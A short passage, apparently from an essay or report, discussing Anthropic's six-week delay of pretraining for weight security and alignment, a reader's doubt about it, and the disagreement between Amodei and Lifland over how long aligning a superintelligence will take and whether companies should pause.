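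Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Amodei's two main reasons are to improve the security around the model's weights and the model's alignment, so the delay serves both approaches. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asks whether Anthropic might simply have finished one round of pretraining and moved on to later stages, as it would have done anyway. Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues.

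Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much time developers need. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small and that a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland thinks learning to align a superintelligence with high confidence will take many years, and wants companies to pause AI research while governments negotiate an international slowdown. If Lifland is right, a 60-to-90-day wait would end long before developers could verify the values of the models they were putting to work.
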